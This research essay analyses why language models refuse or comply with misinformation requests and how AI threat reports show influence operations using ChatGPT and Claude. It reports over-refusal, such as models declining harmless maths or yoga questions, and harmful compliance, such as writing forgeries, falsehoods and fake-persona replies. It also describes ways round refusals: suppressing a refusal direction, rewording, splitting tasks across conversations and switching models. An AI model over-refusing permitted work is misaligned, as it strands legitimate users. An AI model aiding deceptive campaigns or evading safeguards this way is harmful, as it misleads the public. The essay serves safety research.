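The examples used in safety fine-tuning don't mark which part of a request is harmful, so a model can learn to associate any part with refusing. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls the harmless parts "refusal triggers". For example, if a model learns to refuse a request for a fake testimonial video, it may become more likely to refuse other requests for videos.

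To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harm and keep everything else. A request about stealing documents from a filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. GPT-4o then produced three more versions, each less like the original. The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 8B without safety training refused these harmless requests before and after fine-tuning.

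| Harmless request | Before fine-tuning | After training on refusals only | After training on refusals and ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original with the harm removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content in other words | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail may be dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Any details may be dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The results for training only on refusals are weak evidence about what triggers a refusal, because a model trained this way may learn to refuse everything. The last column is better evidence, because refusals became less common as the requests became less similar to the training examples, as expected if the model had learned cues from those examples.

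But rewording the same content made almost no difference. The model seems to have learned to refuse certain subjects and actions more than exact phrases. Kanke cites this work to explain why framing matters so much. That explanation fits if "a political campaign" and "a class of students" count as subjects, but less well if the model is supposed to be reacting to particular wording.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of over-refusal, found a similar process during training. Teaching a model to refuse toxic requests affected its replies to harmless requests that looked toxic especially strongly. Even for ordinary requests, the model's probability of refusing reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training.

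Both studies explain why models refuse harmless requests. Neither shows that harmful requests get through because they lack the usual cues, although that is a natural inference. Outsiders can rarely see the training examples they would need to check it. Xue and colleagues' experiment was also much cruder than commercial training. After fine-tuning with ordinary answers from a standard dataset, their Llama model refused 96% of school maths problems, which no popular chatbot does.

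If models reacted only to learned cues, a claim's truth would make no difference when the rest of the request stayed the same. Claude's refusals in *DeflectBench* varied somewhat between true and contested claims, so cues can't fully explain them. Llama's answers also varied when Khan and colleagues changed only the country in a false claim, but a country's name could be a cue.

### A simple signal that acts early

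Models tend to begin their refusals in the same few ways. When Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, it began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they argue that safety fine-tuning mainly changes the opening words of a reply, and call this "shallow" alignment.

Their evidence came from comparing chat models with the versions that existed before safety training. Given the same harmful answer, the two versions predicted its first few words very differently and the rest similarly. In another test, the researchers made a version of Llama 2 without safety training begin its replies with a refusal phrase, and the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. A model can therefore look safe even if it has learned little more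 than how to start a refusal.

Training examples help explain why models respond to wording more than to falsity. The people who write them don't normally start a harmful article and then refuse partway through, so the model is trained on few examples of stopping. Once it has started an article about a false claim, it will probably finish it.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the signal that starts a refusal. A model processes text as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". In 13 open-weight chat models, refusals mostly stopped when the researchers suppressed the signal in this direction. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests too. For example,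 Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) later found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. But strengthening any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful and harmless requests alike. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model declined, for example whether it cited a policy or asked for more information.

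Recognising harm and refusing seem to be separate in language models. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found an internal signal for each. Strengthening the harmfulness signal made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the refusal signal made them decline without changing whether they judged the instructions harmful. So a model can detect that a request is harmful and still comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signs of harm became clearer as a model continued writing a harmful reply.

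Different training can make refusals less shallow. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages made models about three times as resistant to producing unsafe words, and the effect lasted well beyond the opening of a response. Such training may also make chatbots less useful. Henderson, one of Qi's co-authors, said in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that tighter constraints would sacrifice some usefulness.

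Reasoning before answering often has little effect on whether a model refuses, according to *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026), even though it gives the model time to notice that a claim is false. The researchers tested four open-weight reasoning models and could usually predict whether a model would refuse from its internal state at the first word of its reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. Turning reasoning off left the usual outcome the same for 70% to 97% of requests.

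*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found, by contrast, that poorly aligned reasoning models kept a strong refusal signal while they reasoned, then lost it just before they answered. But in the persuasion tests described earlier, longer reasoning greatly reduced Gemini 3 Pro's attempts to argue for harmful acts. How much reasoning helps therefore probably depends on the model and how its developer trained it.

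This research does more to explain how a refusal happens than why a false claim so often fails to cause one. Although the decision comes early, the model could still have taken the claim's falsity into account. Ri and colleagues found that the signal appears near the end of the user's request, when the model has read nearly all of it. Researchers also found these signals by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, rather than true claims with false ones.

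A better test would use pairs of article requests that differ only in whether the claim is true, limited to claims whose truth the model can judge correctly. If the harmfulness signal were equally weak for both, the model would not be treating falsity as a harm. If the signal were stronger for the false claims but the model still wrote the articles, the problem would be the link between recognising harm and refusing. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method meant to strengthen that link.

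### The same text for different purposes

A novelist, teacher or fact-checker can use the same false article as a propagandist, so there is a case for considering the user's purpose. Developers may therefore want models to be somewhat sensitive to wording.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI policy on wrongdoing under which a model should decline if the user clearly states an intention to cause harm, even if it could otherwise have given the information. GPT-5.5's refusals to help people who said they wanted to manipulate an opponent are at least in the spirit of that rule.

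Models also appear to estimate what the user wants. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) found an internal signal for whether the user seemed benign or hostile, and it predicted refusals. When the researchers altered the signal but kept the request the same, the refusal rate changed. Altering unrelated beliefs about the user didn't have this effect. The refusal rate never fell to zero, so the request itself still mattered.

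Nobody can verify a user's purpose. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a paper about AI agents that act on people's behalf, argues that a system can only estimate intent, because there is no fact on record to check the estimate against. Even if a chatbot confirmed that a user was a teacher, it would not know what the teacher planned to do with the article.

A stated purpose can still be evidence, but only if honest and dishonest users state it at different rates:

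odds of misuse after the statement = odds before × (share of misusers who say it / share of honest users who say it)

Suppose one in ten people who request a false article about vaccines intend to publish it as true, so the odds of misuse are 1 to 9. If 30% of misusers and 30% of honest users say they are teachers, the statement doesn't change those odds. If misusers learn that the statement works and 60% of them start making it, the odds for someone who makes it rise to 2 to 9. An admission of bad intent is much stronger evidence, because few honest users would make one.

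By this reasoning, a model is right to become stricter when a user admits to bad intent, but has little reason to become more lenient when a user claims a good one. A developer might still choose leniency to avoid turning away the honest majority, but that would mean accepting some misuse, since the model can't tell who is really a teacher.

Some results don't look like sensible judgements about purpose. GPT-5.5 refused to help a campaign change the subject from the depth of a lake, and a policy based on likely harm is unlikely to lead to that refusal.

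Models also react differently to the same stated purpose. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested this with cybersecurity tasks, including some that models should refuse. When the user claimed to be doing coursework, GPT-5.6 Terra refused 20.8% of the tasks it should refuse, down from 54.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 refused as many of these as before, but its completion rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.4% to 37.0%. GPT-6.1 Sol hardly changed. These tasks aren't requests for misinformation, but the results show that a stated purpose doesn't make every model more compliant.

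### Claims the model can't recognise as false

A model can't refuse a claim for being false unless it can tell the claim is false. False claims are hardest to recognize in recent news. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o correctly judged 70% of claims from before 2024, but only 49% of those from 2025. The differences between countries suggest that local stories can pose the same problem.

But models can sometimes spot a falsehood without knowing the facts. *Beyond Belief* (2026) had three models rate the credibility of 490 false claims and 466 genuine news items published since September 2024. All three models came out before then, so most of this material was probably new to them. The models still rated the genuine news more than two points higher on average, and removing quotations and the names of US politicians made little difference.

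The models did much worse with newly generated falsehoods. For the two models tested on both kinds of material, the gap between genuine and false items was 1.5 to 1.8 points smaller with the generated items. Those items also differed in format and source, so they weren't necessarily more deceptive. Still, a good score on claims that fact-checkers have already checked may not carry over to new rumours.

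Lack of knowledge can't explain why framing matters so much. Gemini 3.0 Pro had the same information about vaccines when it refused direct requests as when it complied with reframed ones.

The drug-name experiment by Chen and colleagues also counts against ignorance as the main cause. The models did better when the prompt reminded them to recall the facts and allowed them to decline, so they must have had relevant knowledge that they weren't using. Fine-tuning on illogical requests brought rejection rates close to 100%, which suggests that their earlier training had included too few examples of refusing a request because its premise was false.

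Ignorance is an even less plausible explanation for the posts about impossible claims that GPT-5.5 wrote for Yu and colleagues. Missing knowledge is probably a major cause of failures with new or obscure rumours, but a minor one with famous myths.

### Judging the response instead of the request

OpenAI has tried to make its models less dependent on wording by having them reason about written policies, a method it calls deliberative alignment. A model receives a request with the relevant policy, reasons about both and answers. OpenAI then trains the model on the reasoning and the answer but leaves out the policy, so that the model learns to recall it.

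OpenAI used this method for o1 and o3, but o3 still reacted to phrasing. Yuan and colleagues gave it two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. o3 answered the request worded like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one.

GPT-5's training added "safe completions", which shift attention from the user's intent to the content of the response. During training, each response receives a score from 0 to 1 for safety and another for helpfulness, and its reward is the product:

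reward = helpfulness × safety

A dangerous response gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal gets little because it is unhelpful. A refusal that explains the problem and offers a useful alternative gets more, so the model learns to give as much help as it safely can.

OpenAI tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe responses more often than o3, by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and by 10 when it was malicious. These models differed in many other ways, so OpenAI also compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion response more helpful 53% of the time and the other response more helpful 30% of the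 time. The effect of safe-completion training on safety may therefore be smaller than the comparison of GPT-5 Thinking with o3 suggests.

None of these figures measure misinformation, since the topics OpenAI lists are illicit wrongdoing, erotic content, hate speech and private data. Outside tests of later models had mixed results. GPT-5 wrote many health falsehoods through Copilot in November 2025, while GPT-5.1 wrote none through ChatGPT. In *DeflectBench*, GPT-5.5 tended to either refuse or comply fully, and rarely gave the partial help that safe completions are meant to encourage.

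The method may suit misinformation less well than dangerous instructions. A model can make an explanation of explosives safer by leaving out the quantities, but a vague article claiming that vaccines cause autism is still false. The nearest equivalent would be an article that describes the rumour and corrects it. Researchers might record that as a soft refusal, and the teacher who wanted an uncorrected example would not get one. The system scoring the response would also still have to detect that the claim was false. Such systems can rely on superficial cues too. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that refusal-like wording can lead a safety classifier to pass a harmful response.

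### The cost in over-refusal

Developers could get a model to write fewer false articles by making it refuse more requests of all kinds, but it would then give fact-checkers and teachers less help. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) measured this trade-off in three small open-weight models. They trained each on plain refusals, on refusals preceded by reasons, or on pairs of better and worse replies. The table shows how often each model answered harmful requests, many of them disguised, and how often it refused harmless requests that looked harmful.

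| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful answered | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless refused | Gemma 2 9B, harmful answered | Gemma 2 9B, harmless refused | Qwen3 8B, harmful answered | Qwen3 8B, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 65.5% | 6.0% | 72.1% | 0.4% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Plain refusals | 34.3% | 59.6% | 31.0% | 36.0% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Refusals with reasons | 6.7% | 42.8% | 7.9% | 0.8% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
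| Better and worse replies | 1.2% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

All three models did better at both tasks when trained with reasons than when trained on plain refusals. Gemma did especially well, refusing almost no harmless requests, but Llama still refused 43% of them. On a second set of disguised harmful requests, the reasons helped Llama and Gemma only a little and didn't help Qwen. This is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's method, because the reasons justified individual decisions and didn't refer to a company's policy.

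Ri and colleagues are less optimistic about making existing reasoning models think harder about safety. Most of the methods they tested reduced harmful answers largely by making the models refuse more harmless requests too.

Xue and colleagues had more success by changing the harmless examples used in training. They replaced about 22,000 ordinary requests with 248 that resembled the harmful ones but had the harm removed. Their Llama model's refusals of school maths problems fell from 96% to 1%, and its refusals of general questions fell from 57% to 21%, compared with 5% before any safety training. But the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.4% to 8.0% on one test.

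A developer could pair requests for articles about false claims with otherwise identical requests about true ones. The model would then have to use the claim itself to decide whether to refuse. This could work for established myths, but for a new rumour the model would also need a way to look up the facts.

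## How much do refusals hinder real influence operations?

A chatbot that refused every request for a false article could still help an influence operation, because the people running one often also want translations, edits and fake biographies. The best evidence of what they ask for comes from threat reports by AI companies, which can read the conversations of accounts they investigate. These reports describe many requests that chatbots fulfilled and very few that they refused.

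### What operators asked for

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. In the Iranian one, which OpenAI calls Bogus Bylines, the operators invented seven Western journalists and placed almost 100 articles under their names, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. According to Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, the operators routinely gave ChatGPT an English draft, asked it to assess the draft against a publication's submission guidelines, approved its revisions and then asked for a covering email to the editor. They also had it write a professional biography for one of the journalists.

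The Russian campaign, Dark Clark, ran a sham research centre in Latin America, largely to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, wrote most of the centre's original material. But ChatGPT also produced some fakes, including "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

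Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude wrote replies in each account's character and decided whether the account should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) adds several cases. In the No Bell operation, an account probably based in Russia wrote commentary on African politics, much of it published under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who doesn't seem to exist. In Trolling Stone, users in several countries defended an alleged cult leader whom Argentine police had arrested. A Chinese campaign attacked Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister in October 2025. The table summarises the six cases. The published accounts name the product but not the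 model version.

| Operation | What the operators used the model for | Refusal described | Reach | OpenAI's impact rating, 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogus Bylines (ChatGPT) | Editing articles, pitches to editors, a biography, comments | None | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets; comments drew little attention | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |
| Dark Clark (ChatGPT) | Internal reports, some forged documents and audio scripts | None | Some false claims prompted fact-checks and official denials | 5 |
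| Influence service (Claude) | Personas, replies, decisions about which posts to like or share | None | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts; nothing went viral | Not rated |
| No Bell (ChatGPT) | Commentary articles, social media posts | None | Articles on African news sites; little impact on social media | Low 4 |
| Trolling Stone (ChatGPT) | Translation, short news items, comments | None | Some articles on Argentine news sites; few reactions on Facebook | Low 4 |
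| Campaign against Takaichi (ChatGPT) | Planning, editing a status report | Yes, for the planning | Almost no engagement | Not rated |

OpenAI's ratings measure how far content spreads rather than how many people it persuades. A campaign can reach category 4 by getting an article into a mainstream news outlet, even if few people read it. Dark Clark is the first category 5 operation that OpenAI has disrupted, but its operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warns against trusting their claims of impact.

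Refusals are missing from most of these accounts, but the models may still have refused, because companies choose which cases and details to publish. An operator who gave up after the first refusal would probably never appear in a threat report.

Other evidence seems to have helped expose the accounts more than refusals did. Anthropic found its cases with classifiers that check requests and replies, and with tools that summarise large numbers of conversations to reveal patterns. OpenAI began investigating No Bell after a tip from Meta, which could see the campaign's Facebook pages directly. Detection can also be slow. The first Bogus Bylines article that OpenAI found appeared in July 2025, about fifteen months before the company announced the bans.

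### A refused plan that went ahead

The campaign against Takaichi is the clearest published example of a refusal in a real operation. In mid-October 2025, after Takaichi criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign. The user proposed posting hostile comments, sending politicians complaints from fake foreign residents and stirring up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan.

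At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on a campaign that closely followed the proposal. OpenAI concluded that the operation had gone ahead without its model. The refusal therefore seems to have delayed the operators by two weeks at most, and perhaps not at all.

The campaign failed anyway. OpenAI found YouTube videos with no more than four views and posts on X that typically had no reactions. The most popular image on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. The user reported that social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within a few days. Better advice from ChatGPT might have helped a little, but it wouldn't have supplied followers or protected the accounts from removal.

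ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign, but it edited the user's status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI got much of what it knows about the wider Chinese effort from those reports, which describe hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. If ChatGPT had refused to edit them, OpenAI would have lost most of its evidence, while the operators would have lost only help with editing.

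### Requests with nothing false in them

In most refusal tests, researchers request text that supports a known falsehood, but many of the requests in the threat reports would look ordinary to a model or a platform filter. An Iranian operator who wants to improve a column against the war sends the same request as an honest freelancer. These columns deceived readers about who was making the arguments, which, as Mina points out, weren't necessarily false. To refuse for the right reason, ChatGPT would have needed evidence that the supposed author, "Ervin B. Hoskins", didn't exist.

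Translation is even harder to police. The Trolling Stone users had articles about the alleged cult leader translated from Russian into Argentinian Spanish. OpenAI's Model Spec permits models to translate even some restricted content that a user supplies, so a model could do this work without breaking its developer's rules.

Claude's decisions about which posts to like contain no claims. The service that used them also promoted moderate political views, according to Anthropic, so a filter for extremism would have found little to flag. In another case, published by Anthropic in September 2026, an operator gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate his style. Mina reports that the operator used the results in conversations with people who didn't know the activist was being impersonated. Copying a writer's style is a common request, and it becomes deceptive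 only when someone passes off the result as the writer's own.

Some requests contain a clue to their purpose. The No Bell user asked ChatGPT to sound like a human journalist and avoid em-dashes, which many readers associate with chatbots. One of the articles appeared on a Ghanaian website with its dashes missing and a sentence garbled as a result. But students and office workers also ask chatbots to sound less like chatbots. The same user told ChatGPT that an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team, which isn't a reason to refuse an opinion piece, and evidently got the article.

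Models are much better at refusing when requests reveal the whole scheme. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the Anthropic tests described earlier, reports that the fully trained model refused from the start because the tasks plainly broke the company's usage policy. But real operators have little reason to explain their whole scheme to a chatbot. They can ask for a biography in one conversation and an edit in the next, or divide the work between several accounts.

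DisElect, which includes requests for fake profiles and replies, is closer to this way of working than most refusal tests, and most models complied. But every request is for new text, not for improvements to a draft the operator has already written.

### Switching to another model

An operator who gets a refusal from one model can try another. This implies that the strictest models matter less than the most lenient one that writes well enough for the job. In *DeflectBench*, Grok 4.3 refused only 0.1% of requests. If a user had sent every request to all four models, all four would have refused at most about 0.1% of them, however strict Claude and GPT-5.5 were.

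Open-weight models strengthen the argument because they let an operator avoid bans, monitoring and platform filters. A technically skilled operator can also suppress the models' refusals, as Arditi and colleagues did.

Operators use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably Russian, that returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. The No Bell user asked ChatGPT for image prompts for Gemini. The Chinese user claimed that teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines, although OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

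None of these cases proves that a refusal caused the switch. People also choose models for their price, their privacy or their ability to make video. Even in the Takaichi case, it is unclear whether another model or people drew up the final plan. The user's reports mention 300 operators in one province alone, who presumably could write a plan themselves.

The Russian and Iranian operators' behaviour also suggests that the alternatives to ChatGPT weren't as good. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the Dark Clark operators reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. The Iranians did the same. Both groups could have downloaded an open-weight model instead, but they apparently thought ChatGPT was worth the trouble and the risk of exposure. Losing access must therefore have been a setback, though perhaps only an inconvenience.

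### Cost, casual users and detection

Refusals hinder an influence operation more when writing makes up more of the work. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, asked ChatGPT to help with proposals for interference in Africa. The most ambitious proposal had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year, and the user's plans included recruiting local agents and staging large events. If writing took up 5% of such a budget and refusals doubled the cost of writing, the whole campaign would cost only 5% more. For one person with no staff, writing might be most of the work, so the same refusals would be a much bigger obstacle.

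Refusals may also deter people who never planned a campaign. Someone who wants a fake news story to win an argument with a relative may lose interest when a chatbot declines, but no study appears to have measured how many people give up, reword the request or open another chatbot. The health tests suggest that rewording can be easy, at least with Gemini 3.0 Pro.

Refusals can also help a company find accounts worth investigating. If someone asks for twenty fake voter personas, gets a refusal and repeats the request with five different explanations, the sequence is more suspicious than any single request. But refusals alone would flag far too many people. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's million users run influence operations. In one month, 80 of them are refused a misinformation request, and so are 1% of the other users, including teachers and novelists. The company would have about 10,000 accounts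 to examine, and fewer than 1% would belong to operators.

Investigators therefore need other evidence. OpenAI searched the internet for posts that matched text from suspicious accounts, and checked which countries the managers of the Facebook pages that published it were in. A model that complies can help investigators more than one that refuses, because they can use its output to connect the account to the campaign. This doesn't justify writing propaganda for anyone who asks, but a refusal hinders investigators when it drives an operator to a private model before the company has noticed anything.

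Banning an operation's accounts and then publicising it can damage the operation in ways that a refusal can't. After OpenAI exposed the seven fake journalists, some publications removed the journalists' articles or reviewed their own procedures. PeaceVoice, an organisation that had unknowingly passed one of the columns to a Florida newspaper, tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. The operators can create new accounts and names, but they also have to persuade editors who are now more careful to publish them.

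### Can the text fool or persuade people?

Stopping a piece of propaganda prevents more harm if the text would have influenced someone. In the second half of their DisElect study, Williams and colleagues tested one requirement for such influence, that readers mistake the text for human writing. In experiments with 2,340 people, almost every model released since 2022 wrote election disinformation that participants failed to recognise as AI-written more than half the time. Several models' texts passed as human more often than texts written by people.

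Those results concern models from 2024 and earlier, and text that passes as human may not persuade anyone. But passing as human matters to an operation that needs editors to publish its text. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, according to Bot Mutiny.

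Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, directly measured how much chatbots changed people's opinions. Almost 77,000 people in Britain took part, and 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Tailoring the arguments to the individual increased their effect by less than one percentage point on average. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

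Tailoring a message to a persona probably adds little persuasive power, which makes the small rise in compliance with persona-targeted requests somewhat less worrying. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that extra training could make a small open-weight Llama model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so an operator with enough technical skill may not need the best commercial model.

*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) seems to contradict the finding on personalisation. When GPT-4o-mini debated participants using both their personal information and invented statistics, it had a 51% chance of moving a participant's opinion towards its side, compared with 32% for fixed arguments written by people. But only 33 people took part, so the difference is uncertain, and it could have come from the conversation or the invented statistics rather than the personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues'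 study is much stronger evidence about personalisation.

Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o increased people's belief in conspiracy theories by similar amounts with and without its standard safeguards. Without them, it was about as good at promoting a theory as at refuting one. Participants also trusted AI more after it argued for a theory than after it argued against one.

Later safeguards may do better, as GPT-5.2's refusals suggest. The harm also wasn't necessarily permanent. A model reversed the increase in belief by telling participants afterwards that the earlier arguments had been misleading and correcting them. An operator wouldn't arrange such a correction, but a friend or another chatbot might provide one.

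These experiments probably overstate what an influence operation can achieve with the same model. Participants were paid to read or talk, and in Costello and colleagues' study they discussed a theory they had chosen themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message of about 200 words. Most refusal tests ask for a fixed text, which people on social media can scroll past.

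### Does cheap text matter?

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. The internet already has far more misinformation than anyone could read, and most people see little of it. Those who see a lot are a small group who often seek it out because they distrust mainstream institutions or hold strong partisan views. Producing more articles doesn't enlarge that group or give anyone more time to read. Better writing may not help much either, because believable lies were already easy to write. On this view, even if chatbots refused every request for misinformation, it would have little effect on what people believe.

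Narayanan and Kapoor reached a similar conclusion in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. For the deceptive cases, they argued that people could have made similar content cheaply without AI. Most of the cases were images, audio and video, but the argument about cost applies even more strongly to text, which anyone can type.

The threat reports give good evidence that distribution matters. A Rybar-linked user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. The most popular got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. The texts differed, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but wording is unlikely to explain much of such a large gap. The Chinese unit whose reports OpenAI read had made over 50,000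 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them received more than 300 shares or comments.

Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* also describes AI-enabled operations that mass-produce poor content and get little engagement. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in 2024 that AI doesn't solve an operator's main problem, getting content in front of people in a believable way, LAist reported. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) found no significant increase in the operations' audiences due to the company's services. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, although it has since published cases less favorable to itself.

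One reply to the sceptics is that operators can buy some distribution. NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation* bought fake engagement for its own test posts and found that it was still widely available across platforms. The tests weren't political, and purchased likes aren't real readers, but they can make a post look popular, which might persuade a few real people to read it.

A better reply is that good writing can itself win distribution. The Iranian articles reached readers because editors accepted them, and one of the outlets had almost two million Facebook followers. The same operators' social media comments went nearly unnoticed. ChatGPT helped with the problem Nimmo described by fitting each article to a publication's requirements. But as The Jerusalem Post noted, OpenAI compared the fake journalists to "Alice Donovan", a Russian invention from 2017, before ChatGPT existed.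 The method was already possible, and AI made it easier for people who write poor English.

Chatbots could also weaken the sceptics' argument about demand. A person who would never look for a propaganda site may ask a chatbot about vaccines, and the business operating that chatbot may have told it to lie. The operator already has the person's attention, and its chatbot can hold the kind of conversation that persuaded people more than a fixed message did in the experiments. Refusing malicious system instructions may therefore matter more than refusing to write another article for an account with 800 followers.

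The known cases may also be unrepresentative. Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, warned in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* against reading too much into OpenAI's early findings. Companies can describe only the operations they catch on their own products. Someone using an open-weight model to write a few good articles would be much harder to find than a network that posts the same slogan thousands of times.

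People wrote most of the research for Dark Clark, the operation with OpenAI's highest rating, and a stricter model wouldn't have stopped them, which supports the sceptics. But ChatGPT wrote the operation's forged documents and audio scripts, which are close to what refusal tests measure, and some of them circulated.
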